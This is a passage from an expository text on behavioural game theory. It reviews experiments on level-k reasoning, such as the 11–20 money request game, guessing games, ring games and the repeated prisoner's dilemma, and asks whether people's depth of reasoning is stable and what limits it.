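*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin 2018, published in *Experimental Economics* in 2021) proposes a test that varies how many steps of reasoning a given level requires. Subjects play ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on his own choice and that of the next player in the ring. They play some of these games simultaneously and others in sequence. In the sequential games, a player needs one more step of reasoning to choose as an Lk should. Someone who plays as an L2 in the simultaneous games because he can reason only two steps will therefore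 fail to do so in the sequential ones. Someone who can reason further but believes the others are L1s can take the extra step and still choose as an L2.

This seriously challenges the usual reading of the type counts. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 14 L2 players all behave as if their partner were an L1, but some may have been at the limit of their ability while others could have reasoned much further. The trained students only partly answer this challenge, because they show that most people can follow a longer argument once they have been taught it, whereas Jin asks how many steps people can take on their own.

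Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, distinguish a person's cognitive level, which is how deeply he can reason, from his behavioural level, which is the depth of reasoning his choice reflects. In their reading of recent experiments, beliefs often determine the behavioural level before a person reaches his cognitive limit, but they say that nobody fully understands how general this is. A player who stopped because of his beliefs should reason further when he learns that a new opponent does, whereas a player who has reached his cognitive limit will choose as before.

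## The 11–20 request game, and what raises or lowers a player's level

Testing whether a person's level changes with the opponent or the stakes is easier when one choice reveals the level. In a guessing game, a single guess of 22 has several explanations, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford needed sixteen games per person to separate them. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a much simpler game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

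### One request for each level

A person who ignores the other player will request 20, because it is the largest amount on offer. That request also suits someone who dislikes risk, because it guarantees 20. Arad and Rubinstein therefore treat 20 as the L0 choice. An L1 player expects the other to request 20, so he requests 19 and hopes to receive 39. An L2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and an L3 player expects 18 and requests 17.

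An L1 player would still request 19 if he thought that L0 players choose at random. Any request below 20 would then have a one-in-ten chance of winning the bonus, which would add 2 shekels on average, so 19 would be worth 21 shekels while 18 and 20 would each be worth 20. An L2 player's best request is 18 whenever he thinks the other player is more than 52.5 percent likely to request 19, whatever he believes about the other possible requests. In the two-thirds game, by contrast, even a little doubt about whether the others are L1s changes the best guess.

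The game has no dominated choices, so a D1 player has none to delete. Winning the bonus also doesn't reduce the other player's payoff, so kindness gives no one a reason to forgo it.

No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by changing. The best response to any request above 11 is one shekel less, and the best response to 11 is 20. In the symmetric equilibrium, players therefore choose at random, with probabilities that give every request they use the same average payoff. A request of 20 always pays 20, so the others must average 20 too. A request of 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the probability that the opponent requests 20, so that probability must be 5 percent. For 18 to average 20, the probability of 19 must be 10 percent. The same calculation gives 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15.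 A request of 14 would average only 19, so nobody goes lower than 15.

### What students requested

Arad and Rubinstein ran the game in economics classes at Tel Aviv University, with undergraduates who had not studied game theory. The basic version had 108 players. Another 72 played a "cycle" version, which makes 20 slightly more attractive because a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other requests 11. A further 53 played a "costless" version, in which 20 pays 20 and every other number pays 17 plus the possible bonus, so a player loses nothing by moving from 19 to a lower number.

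| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | L0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | L1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | L2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | L3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | L4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 15 | L5 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 14 | L6 | 0% | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| 13 | L7 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | L8 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| 11 | L9 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

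The equilibrium column applies to the basic and cycle versions. In the costless version, equilibrium players choose each number from 15 to 20 with 15 percent probability and 14 with 10 percent probability. Players' requests differ significantly from equilibrium in all three versions.

The most common levels in the basic game are 3 and 2, but in both variants they are 1 and 2. Level 1 and level 2 players make up 42 percent of subjects in the basic game, 69 percent in the cycle version and 61 percent in the costless version. Small rule changes are therefore enough to change whether most players are level 1 or level 2, even among similar students. The upper limit on players' levels is more stable, with requests from 17 to 20 making up 80, 92 and 84 percent of choices in the three versions.

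After the students had chosen, Arad and Rubinstein asked them, without warning, to explain their choices. In the basic game, nearly everyone who requested 18 or 19 described the steps of level-k reasoning, as did 77 percent of those who requested 17. Students who requested 16 or less often said that they had guessed. Only one described 16 as the result of four steps, so the labels from L4 upwards show only which number a student requested, not how the student reasoned. The cognitive hierarchy model fits the basic game best when τ is 2.36, well above the usual 1.5. That model assumes that players expect their opponents to be a mixture of lower levels. The students' explanations did not mention such a mixture, but someone who wrote that "most" people would request 19 may have had one in mind.

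Students who took the extra steps of reasoning to reach 17 or 16 could expect to earn more than those who stopped at 19 or 18. Against the requests that students actually made in the basic game, 17 earned an average of 23 shekels and 16 earned 22.4, compared with 20.4 for 18 and 20.2 for 19. Yet only 6 percent of students requested 16.

Students went no deeper in the costless version, which is evidence against the idea that they stop at 17 because each further step gives up another certain shekel. The wording of the costless version draws attention to 20, which may have moved students back towards L1. But the cycle version also draws attention to 20 and keeps the cost of each step, and requests in the two versions do not differ significantly.

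Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people stop because they do not expect others to take more than two steps. The cycle version supports this, since more students chose 19 when they had reason to expect more requests of 20. Arad and Rubinstein also suggest a deeper cause, that most people cannot follow a sentence with five nested clauses of the form "A thinks that B thinks". But they point out that a player can go from 20 to 19 to 18 to 17 by remembering only the last number. A fourth step is no harder than the third, so difficulty alone does not easily explain why so few students took it.

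### When another step is worth the effort

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, explain how the costs and benefits of thinking set a person's capacity, the deepest step he would reach in a given game. The k-th step of reasoning takes effort c(k) and has value v(k). A player keeps going as long as the next step is worth at least its cost, so his capacity is the smallest k for which

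c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

The player looks only one step ahead, because he cannot weigh up ideas that he hasn't had yet. Alaoui and Penta do not claim that people consciously do this calculation, only that they behave as if they did. The effort a step takes depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think through, while the step's value depends only on the payoffs. Raising the stakes therefore never reduces the number of steps. Later steps need not take more effort than earlier ones. A player who suddenly sees the pattern in the 11–20 game may find that all the remaining steps take almost no effort, and a slightly larger prize could then take him from three steps to the end of the argument.

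If a player expects his opponent to play at level m, then

level shown = the smaller of his capacity and m + 1.

A player with a capacity of 5 who expects his opponent to play at level 2 requests 17, the L3 choice. An observer can't tell from this request that he could have reasoned two steps further. A player with a capacity of 2 requests 18 even against an opponent he considers brilliant, because he can't work out what such an opponent would do. Ordinary level-k theory doesn't allow for a player who believes his opponent reasons further than he can.

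The level a player expects from his opponent may also depend on what he thinks the opponent believes about him. Suppose he has a capacity of 5 and thinks his opponent has a capacity of 3. If he thinks the opponent respects his ability, he expects L3 play and responds at level 4. If he thinks the opponent takes him for an L1, he expects L2 play and responds at level 3.

### Larger bonuses and different opponents

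To test the model, Alaoui and Penta had 120 undergraduates at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona play a modified 11–20 game. In their version, both players receive an extra 10 tokens if they make the same request. The best response to 11 is then 11 instead of 20, so more steps of reasoning never lead back to a high request. The bonus for requesting one less than the opponent was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Each token was worth 5 euro cents. Subjects faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end.

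Alaoui and Penta also divided the subjects into two groups, one of which the subjects would probably regard as better at this kind of game. In half of the sessions, the groups were students of mathematics and sciences (including economics) and students of humanities. In the other half, they were high and low scorers on a test of logic puzzles. Each subject played against a member of his own group, against a member of the other group, and against a number that someone in the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The last condition tests whether people allow for what their opponent believes about his own opponent.

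| Average request | Against own group | Against other group | Against other group's play within itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stronger" group, bonus 20 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| "Stronger" group, bonus 80 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.9 |
| "Weaker" group, bonus 20 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| "Weaker" group, bonus 80 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus significantly lowered requests in all six comparisons. In the "stronger" group, the most common levels rose from 1 and 2 to 2 and 3.

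The evidence that a player's level depends on the opponent is weaker. With the small bonus, the "stronger" group requested more, and so showed a lower level, when facing the "weaker" group. The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level when they played that group directly, but clearly significant when the opposing number came from a game between two of its members. The "weaker" group did not adjust to its opponents, which is consistent with the model if its members were already at their capacity. With the large bonus, the "stronger" group did not adjust either. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these subjects expected the other group to think just as hard when there was more to win, but they had not predicted this.

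The averages are a poor measure of depth. The "weaker" group made lower requests throughout, probably because some of them were guessing, and random requests average 15.5. If every request reflected a level, the lower averages would mean that this group reasoned more deeply.

A larger bonus can also lower requests without making anybody think further. Suppose a player believes his opponent has a 20 percent chance of requesting 20, 30 percent of 19, 40 percent of 18 and 10 percent of 17. With a bonus of 20, his best request is 18, which is worth 28 tokens on average. With a bonus of 80, his best request is 17, which is worth 50 tokens, compared with 46 for 18. He would appear to have moved from L2 to L3, although his beliefs and the amount of thinking he has done are the same, because the larger bonus makes the certain tokens matter less. The experiment shows that higher stakes change the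 level people appear to have, but it is weaker evidence that they change the reasoning. The same caution applies to the apparent rise in depth when Camerer and colleagues raised the stakes in guessing games.

The same difficulty arises when Alaoui and Penta apply their model to Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's version of the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one also pays the other a penalty. About 80 percent of people chose numbers close to 180, the equilibrium, when the penalty was 180, and about 80 percent chose numbers close to 300 when it was 5. More reasoning under the larger penalty would explain this, but Alaoui and Penta acknowledge that L1 players who expect a random opponent would too, because the larger penalty lowers their best response from 290 to 180 with no change in depth.

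### Graduate students and random computers

An experimenter can change what people believe about their opponents without changing the payoffs. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues did this with the two-thirds guessing game in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (2012). New York University undergraduates played for $10 in groups of eight. Some played against each other. Others faced seven economics graduate students who had training in such games and had already made their guesses while playing among themselves. A third set faced seven computers, which they knew would pick numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

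| | Other undergraduates | Graduate students | Random computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 91 | 99 | 85 |
| Average guess | 35.1 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Near the L1 guess (30 to 37) | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Near the L2 guess (20 to 25) | 18% | 20% | – |
| Near the L3 guess (13 to 16) | 8% | 5% | – |
| Below 1 | 0% | 10% | – |

Against computers that choose at random, anyone who can reason at least one step should guess about 32 or 33, and further steps don't change that answer. Forty-nine percent of subjects guessed near there, about the same as the 51 percent who guessed near L1, L2 or L3 against other undergraduates. One would expect this if people who guess 22 or 15 against their classmates go back to 33 when they know their opponents are choosing at random. The average guess hardly changed, so the average alone would not have revealed this shift.

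Facing graduate students had a different effect. The combined share of guesses near L2 and L3 stayed almost the same (26 and 25 percent), while a tenth of subjects guessed zero or nearly zero. Agranov and colleagues explain the shift by assuming that each undergraduate thinks the graduates are exactly one level above him. Under this assumption, an L1 would expect the graduates to guess 22 and would guess about 15, but guesses near 15 became less common. The results suggest that some people played the equilibrium because their opponents were trained, and many others changed little.

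Agranov and colleagues also had 54 students at the University of British Columbia make eight guesses, one for each possible mix of graduates and computers among their seven opponents. The average guess fell from 38.6 against seven computers to 30.8 against seven graduates, and the estimate of τ doubled from 0.81 to 1.62. An estimate of τ from one experiment therefore depends partly on whom the subjects thought they were playing.

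This change came from 23 of the 54 students, who lowered their guesses, or left them unchanged, each time a graduate replaced a computer. Their average fell from 34.3 to 16.2. Another 24 students moved up and down without any pattern, five never changed their guess, and two moved upwards. An average guess of 16.2 is right for people who expect the graduates to average about 24. (Agranov and colleagues give this expectation as 14.8 in one place and 24.3 in another, but only the second figure fits.) So even these 23 students did not, on average, expect trained economists to guess anywhere near the equilibrium.

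The list of eight mixtures probably had little influence on the students' guesses, even though it might suggest that their guesses ought to change. Their guesses for seven computers and for seven graduates closely matched those of the New York students who had seen only one of these cases.

Agranov and colleagues' experiment shows that many people fail to take one step of reasoning unprompted, even when they know exactly how their opponents will choose, so mistaken beliefs about other people cannot explain the failure. Their conclusion that about half of the subjects were incapable of even one step is too strong. The subjects made one guess during a classroom session that took less than ten minutes, including instructions, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford's trained students usually made the exact L1 guess against a random computer.

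### Noisy introspection

The requests in Arad and Rubinstein's basic game could also come from people who tend to choose better-paying options, with some error. The three most popular requests, 17, 18 and 19, all earned more than the certain 20 against what the students actually did, so such people would choose them often too. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, rearranged the numbers to separate this explanation from level-k reasoning.

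The amounts from 11 to 20 are in a row of ten boxes, and each player chooses one box. A player receives the amount in that box, plus 20 points if it is immediately to the left of the other player's. In the baseline arrangement, the amounts rise from 11 to 20 from left to right, which gives the original game. In the "extreme" arrangement, they fall from 19 to 11, with 20 at the far right. In the "moderate" arrangement, 15 is next to 20 and 19 is in the middle.

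If L0 players take 20, the level-k model predicts the same positions in every arrangement. L1 players choose the box next to 20, L2 players the box next to that, and so on. In the extreme arrangement, L1 players therefore choose 11, and only L9 players choose 19.

Seventy-two students in Zurich played all three arrangements without feedback. Their baseline choices closely matched Arad and Rubinstein's, with 10 percent at L0 and 77 percent at L1 to L3. But the share who took 20 rose from 10 percent in the baseline to 18 percent in the moderate arrangement and 27 percent in the extreme one. Many also chose 19 wherever it was, even where the new order made it the L9 choice.

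The payoffs explain why. In the baseline game, trying to undercut an opponent who takes 20 means giving up one certain point, so it is worthwhile if he is more than 5 percent likely to take 20. In the extreme arrangement it means giving up nine points, so it is worthwhile only if he is more than 45 percent likely to take 20. Choosing 19 gives up one point in any arrangement, and a player who is unsure about his opponent will naturally start with options that sacrifice little.

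Goeree and colleagues' noisy introspection model builds this uncertainty into each step. If a choice a has expected payoff π(a), a player makes it with probability

P(a) = exp(π(a)/μ) / Σ exp(π(b)/μ),

where the sum covers all the available choices b, and μ measures noise. When μ is near zero, players almost always choose the best option, and when it is very large, they choose at random. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players respond noisily to them, level-2 players respond noisily to level-1 players, and so on. The main difference from the usual level-k estimates is that players expect noise from others.

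Goeree and colleagues estimated the model from the baseline game alone and used it to predict choices in five others: the two rearrangements and three parallel games with amounts from 1 to 10 and a bonus of 8. They report that models in which players expect noise predicted best.

Part of the evidence against level-k depends on assuming that L0 players choose 20. If they choose at random instead, an L1 player in the extreme arrangement chooses 19, which is worth 21 points on average. An L2 player who expects 19 cannot undercut it, because there is no box further to the left, and so chooses 20. A level-k model with random L0 players therefore also predicts choices of 19 and 20. Goeree and colleagues considered both assumptions about L0 in their comparison, but the choice of 19 in the extreme arrangement does not by itself prove that players expect noise.

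The students' stated beliefs are more direct evidence. Before one set of games, Goeree and colleagues asked them to predict how many of the other 23 people in the session would choose each box, and paid them for accuracy. In the games with amounts from 11 to 20, none of the 216 predictions put everyone in a single box, and 87 percent spread people over three to seven boxes. This contradicts the strict level-k model but not Arad and Rubinstein's looser version, in which a player thinks only that the level below his own is the most likely. In the baseline game, the two versions usually lead to the same request because a player who is wrong by one step loses only one point. In the extreme arrangement, a player with the looser beliefs may have good reason not to choose the L1 box.

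## Whether a person keeps the same level from game to game

In the 11–20 game, students' apparent levels changed when the bonus was larger or the opponent was different. Levels would still be useful if each person's level otherwise stayed the same, because a researcher could measure it in one game and use it to predict the person's choices in another.

The claim that "most people are level 1 or level 2" may mean any of three things. It may mean that each person has a fixed level. It may mean only that people keep their ranking, so that if Anne reasons further than Bob in one game, she also does so in others, even though both go further in easy games than in hard ones. Or it may mean that the share of people at each level hardly changes from game to game. This last claim can be true even if nobody's level is predictable. If half of a group play at level 1 and half at level 2, and everybody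 switches in the next game, half the group is still at each level.

Camerer and colleagues' estimates of τ describe only the population. Georganas, Healy and Weber tested all three claims on the same people in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (working paper 2014, journal article 2015).

### The same students in two families of games

Georganas and colleagues had 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University play ten games without feedback. Four were "undercutting games", which the researchers had invented to encourage level-k reasoning. In one version, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. The number 4 beats 5, 6 and 7, while 3 beats 4, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 2. The winner takes $10 from the loser, and most other combinations pay nothing. An L1 player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks 4, which beats three numbers and loses to only one. An L2 player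 picks 3, an L3 player picks 2, and anyone at a higher level picks 1, which is also the equilibrium choice.

The other six were two-person guessing games like Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, in which each player tries to guess his own target times his partner's guess. After finishing all ten games, the students could go through them again up to four times and revise their choices. This made it less likely that someone would show a higher level in later games just because of practice.

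Georganas and colleagues then gave each student one level for the undercutting games and another for the guessing games. They used Costa-Gomes and Crawford's error model but limited the possible types to L0, L1, L2, L3 and equilibrium. In the undercutting games, 28 percent of students were L1, 27 percent L2, 5 percent L3 and 35 percent equilibrium players. In the guessing games, 50 percent were L1, 10 percent L2, 10 percent L3 and 28 percent equilibrium players. L1 and L2 together made up 55 percent of students in the undercutting games and 60 percent in the guessing games, so the population looks fairly stable.

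Individual students' levels were not stable. The table shows how often a student had the same level in two games or families, and how often two students kept or reversed their order by level. The last two rows leave out pairs who tied in at least one of the two games or families, so those percentages do not add up to 100.

| | Between undercutting games | Between guessing games | From one family to the other |
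|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 58% | 35% | 27% |
| Same level, expected by chance | 26% | 31% | 29% |
| Pairs of students who kept their order | 45% | 22% | 23% |
| Pairs of students who reversed their order | 13% | 20% | 25% |

A student's level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other. In the transition table, 29 of the 116 students (25 percent) had the same level in both families, compared with 27 percent expected by chance. Of the 41 students who played equilibrium in the undercutting games, 23 became L1s in the guessing games and only 10 (24 percent) played equilibrium again. Students who had been L1s in the undercutting games were more likely than those 41 to play equilibrium in the guessing games (36 percent).

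The students' rankings did not carry over from one family of games to the other either. If Anne had a higher level than Bob in the undercutting games, Bob was slightly more likely than Anne to have the higher level in the guessing games. So the changes in level did not come simply from all the students finding one family harder and dropping a level or two.

In the undercutting games, most students kept their level from one game to the next, and pairs of students whose ranking by level stayed the same outnumbered pairs whose ranking reversed by more than three to one. In the guessing games, levels and rankings hardly persisted, and even the share of students at each level was unstable, ranging across the six games from 37 to 71 percent for L1 and from 1 to 43 percent for L0. The claim that the population's mix of levels is stable therefore holds for the pooled games but fails for individual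 guessing games.

### Changing levels or poor measurements?

A person's level can appear to change between games because the person reasons differently or because the analyst measured it badly. Bad measurement is a serious possibility in the guessing games, where only 14 percent of guesses exactly matched the guesses predicted by L1, L2, L3 or equilibrium, compared with 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. For most students, the assigned level therefore depended on how the error model treats guesses that fit no type exactly.

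Georganas and colleagues acknowledge that the error model favours some types. An L1 player is unsure what his partner will guess, so a moderately wrong guess lowers his expected payoff only slightly, given his beliefs. The model therefore counts a wide range of guesses as L1 mistakes, and would label many people L1 even if they guessed at random. It also favours equilibrium, because the equilibrium guess is often at the edge of the permitted range, where mistakes can go in only one direction.

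If the guessing-game levels are mostly noise, they cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if students do have a stable depth of reasoning. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a level estimated from a few guesses predicts poorly, but weaker evidence that people have no stable depth of reasoning.

Georganas and colleagues prefer the explanation that level-k reasoning is only one of several ways people approach an unfamiliar game. Undercutting games prompt people to think about beating the other player's choice, but guessing games may not, unless the experimenter first teaches people to work out best responses. The Ohio State students had short instructions and no test on the rules, unlike Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects. An earlier draft by Georganas and colleagues, from 2012, reports another result that supports this explanation. When they changed the payoffs of a guessing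 game so that one guess was best whatever the partner did, the students' guesses hardly changed, and very few chose the new best guess, which people calculating best responses should have noticed.

But Costa-Gomes and Crawford's better-prepared subjects were not very consistent either. When Georganas and colleagues estimated a separate level for each of these subjects in each game, a subject's level was the same in two games only 42 percent of the time. Someone who matches L1 in nine of sixteen games is clearly an L1 by Costa-Gomes and Crawford's standard, but the 42 percent figure also reflects that person's choices in the other seven.

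Results from other sets of similar games are more encouraging. Stahl and Wilson estimated types from nine matrix games and checked them against three others. They counted 35 of 48 subjects as stable, but required only a 15 percent probability that a subject had kept the same type. In the 22 mixed-equilibrium games that Camerer and colleagues studied, a subject's average level in the first half explained 37 percent of the variation in the second half, according to a personal communication from Camerer to Georganas and colleagues. That is a correlation of about 0.6, which is useful for prediction but far from showing that each subject has a fixed level.

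Failure to think strategically may carry over between games better than any particular level does. Georganas and colleagues cite an experiment by José de Sousa, Guillaume Hollard and Antoine Terracol in which people who played non-strategically in ten guessing contests were more likely to do so in the 11–20 game.

### Counting layers of belief without an L0

Every level-k estimate depends on an assumption about L0, the starting point of the reasoning. If that assumption is wrong, everyone's estimated level may be wrong, and by different amounts in different games. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, avoided the assumption by using ring games like Jin's, where each player has to predict one neighbour.

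Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, explain the idea with two small games. In both games, two players each choose a, b or c, and the second player has the same payoffs:

| Second player's choice | If the first player chooses a | If the first player chooses b | If the first player chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| b | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| c | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The two games differ only in the first player's payoffs. Whatever the second player does, the first player earns most from a in Game 1 and from c in Game 2. A second player who believes the first player is rational therefore expects a in Game 1 and answers with a, then expects c in Game 2 and answers with b. A second player who ignores the first player's payoffs has no reason to change her choice, because her own payoffs are the same in both games. The experimenter can tell these two types apart without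 knowing what the type who ignores the payoffs expects the first player to do, so there is no need to specify an L0.

In a longer ring, the changed payoffs can belong to somebody two or three places away. A player then has a reason to change her choice only if she thinks about what her neighbour expects that person to do, and each extra place in the ring tests one more layer of belief.

In Kneeland's data, 93 percent of subjects were rational, meaning that they best-responded to some belief. Of all subjects, 71 percent also believed that others were rational, 44 percent also believed that others believe in rationality, and 22 percent went at least one layer further. Each group contains the next, so subtracting the next group's share from a group's own share gives the share of subjects who stopped at that layer.

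An L1 player is rational but need not think that anyone else is. An L2 player also acts as if others are rational, and an L3 player acts as if others also believe that others are rational, so levels can be compared with orders of rationality. The last column below shows the Poisson distribution from the CH model. Equilibrium players count as "3 or more".

| Layers or steps | Ring games (Kneeland) | Undercutting games (Georganas and colleagues) | Guessing games (Georganas and colleagues) | CH model, τ = 1.5 |
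|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 4% | 2% | 22% |
| 1 | 22% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 27% | 27% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 or more | 44% | 41% | 38% | 19% |

Kneeland's subjects held at least 2.3 layers on average, counting everyone in the top group as stopping at four. Of these subjects, 49 percent stopped at one or two, so the claim that most people reason one or two steps narrowly fails in her data. The claim holds for a bare majority in the undercutting games, where many students chose 1. Compared with the CH model at its default value, all three experiments have far fewer people at zero and about twice as many at three or more.

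The ring games may themselves encourage deeper reasoning, because one player in the ring has an obviously best choice and people can start reasoning from there. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect the measured number of layers so much that the measurement is no longer valid. They propose a new class of ring games intended to avoid this problem.

### Limited ability or doubts about other people

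Friedenberg and colleagues used Kneeland's data to find out whether people stop at a given level because they can't reason further or because they doubt that others are rational.

Suppose the second player in the example thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the first player is rational and a 20 percent chance that he instead looks for his lucky number, 6, among his possible payoffs. Looking for 6 would lead him to choose c in Game 1 and b in Game 2. Her best choices are then a in Game 1 and c in Game 2. Her choice changes between the games, so she must have thought about how the first player's payoffs affect his behaviour. But she would choose differently if she were certain that he is rational.

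Friedenberg and colleagues measured two limits for each subject. The rationality bound is the number of layers over which she reasons that people are rational. The cognitive bound is the number of layers over which she reasons that people have some method of choosing, sensible or not. If her cognitive bound is higher than her rationality bound, inability to reason about other people's reasoning cannot fully explain why she stopped at the rationality bound.

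Friedenberg and colleagues found a cognitive bound of 1 for 12 percent of subjects, 2 for 22 percent, 3 for 28 percent and at least 4 for 38 percent. Among subjects with a rationality bound of only 1 or 2, 47 percent had a higher cognitive bound. The gap was most common among subjects with a cognitive bound of at least 4, of whom 54 percent had a lower rationality bound, compared with 24 percent of those with a cognitive bound of 3. They also simulated subjects who had no gap but made random errors, and these simulations did not reproduce the pattern.

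Their figures imply that about three in ten of all subjects had a gap. For the rest, the two limits coincided, as they would if ability were the constraint. Jin found that more than half of the L2 and L3 players could not take the extra step that the sequential ring games required. Those players' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have obvious but wrong answers, fitted this classification. The two results seem compatible. Of the people who stop early, roughly half appear to have reached their limit, while the others appear able to go further.

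A person's apparent level may also change between games because they doubt that other people are rational. In another example from Friedenberg and colleagues, Bob chooses L or R, and R always pays him more. Ann chooses U or D. U pays her 10 if Bob chooses L and nothing if he chooses R. D pays her 10 if Bob chooses R and x, which is less than 10, if he chooses L. If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she chooses D whatever x is.

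Suppose she is only 80 percent sure that Bob will choose R. If x is 0, D is worth 8 to her on average and U is worth 2, so she chooses D. If x is −90, D is worth −10 on average, so she chooses U. An analyst would credit her with two steps of reasoning in one game and one step in the other, although her belief about Bob is the same in both. This may explain some of the instability in the Ohio State experiment, though nobody has shown how much.

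### Whether tests of ability predict a person's level

If depth of reasoning is a stable mental ability, other tests of ability should predict it. Georganas and colleagues gave their students five short tests before the games: ten IQ questions from Mensa, a test of memory for strings of digits, the Cognitive Reflection Test, a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes, and a problem about bidding for a company whose owner knows more than the buyer.

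IQ and memory did not predict levels in either family of games. In the undercutting games, only the eye test predicted levels, with L0s and L1s scoring lower. In the guessing games, only the Cognitive Reflection Test did, with L2s scoring higher than L3s and equilibrium players. Five tests in two families make ten comparisons, so two results at this level of significance (p = 0.015 and 0.010) are weak evidence, especially as neither test predicted levels in both families.

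It makes some sense that L2s had the best reflection scores. Most students in the guessing games were classified as L1s, so L2 was the most profitable type, and a good reasoner who judged the others correctly would have stopped at L2.

Other researchers have mostly found that ability does predict levels. Terence Burnham and co-workers found that people who scored higher on a 20-minute cognitive test made lower guesses in a guessing contest. David Gill and Victoria Prowse studied guessing games that the same people played repeatedly. Nagel had shown that guesses in such games can fall without anybody thinking more deeply, so Gill and Prowse's model lets the assumed behaviour of L0 players change over time. People with higher cognitive ability showed higher levels, were more likely to converge towards equilibrium, and earned more. However, de Sousa and co-workers found no relationship between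 chess players' ratings and how likely they were to play strategically, so skill at one demanding game of strategy may not carry over to another.

### Levels in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people have to plan further ahead. In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both defected, each earned 25 points. If both cooperated, each earned 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After every round, there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play another.

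In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so all levels from L1 upwards defect and cannot be told apart. Gill and Rosokha therefore studied plans for a whole match. 394 students at Purdue University played 25 matches with random partners. At the start of each match, they chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting, always cooperating, or tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the first and last matches, they also estimated what percentage of other students would choose each plan, and earned money for accuracy.

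An L1 player in this model expects others to choose each plan with about a 10 percent chance and picks a plan that does well against that mixture. An L2 player responds to the plans that an L1 would choose. L1s and L2s may choose the same plan, so their stated beliefs are needed to tell them apart. When cooperation paid only 32, for example, always defecting was the best response both to random plans and to the belief that everyone else would always defect.

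Gill and Rosokha counted students as a given level even if their stated beliefs and choice of plan fell somewhat short of the best possible payoff. They set this allowance at 11 to 12 percent, which put the most students in exactly one level. Hardly anyone would have fitted a level if they had allowed no error, and nearly everyone would have fitted both levels if they had allowed too much.

| | First match | 25th match |
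|---|---|---|
| Fits only L1 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Fits only L2 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

They describe the share that fits one level, 35 percent in the first match and 40 percent in the last, as substantial. They chose the allowance in a way that makes this share as large as possible. They also excluded L3 and above from the analysis because they thought such reasoning would be implausibly laborious with ten plans to consider. The analysis can therefore show that some people reason as L1s or L2s do, but not that few people go further.

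Among students who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of visual patterns were 9 percentage points more likely to be L2s. An experiment with 116 students and noisier levels could easily miss this modest effect, which may be why Georganas and colleagues found so little. The findings on personality were inconsistent. More anxious students were somewhat more likely to be L2s here, while Gill and Prowse had linked higher levels to a trait that includes emotional stability.

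Experience had a larger effect. Students who fitted exactly one level were 22 percentage points more likely to be L2s in the last match than in the first. The number who thought all ten plans about equally likely fell from 187 to 113. But this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was reasoning further. By the last match, the students had watched 24 opponents play, and Gill and Rosokha had earlier found in the same data that meeting a cooperative opponent made students more optimistic about others. A student who has often met defectors may expect defection because she has seen it, and in the sessions where cooperation paid least, her beliefs would then look like an L2's. The first match is better evidence of reasoning, though by then the students had already practised against themselves and tested the plans on one another.

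Higher levels did not make students consistently more or less cooperative. In the first match, 84 percent of L2s chose always to defect when cooperation paid 32, but none chose a plan that began with defection when it paid 48. These figures include students who fitted both levels, assigned to the level that better matched their beliefs. So even if a person's level were fixed, someone who knew it would still have to work out what it implied in each new game.

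Discussion with a partner can also change a person's level. Georganas and colleagues note that in Burchardi and Penczynski's team experiments, players' estimated levels changed after they communicated. They do not think this shows randomness in people's levels, and a good argument from a team-mate is an obvious reason to change one's mind. But a level measured when someone decides alone may not apply after that person has discussed the game with someone else.

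## Matching and avoiding others without communication

In most of the games described so far, a player who reasons far enough arrives at a single equilibrium. Many other games have several equilibria, and two players may not be able to work out which one to aim for, even if they reason perfectly about the payoffs. They would normally choose one by talking or following precedent, so having neither matters most in these games.

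### Cooperating or playing safe

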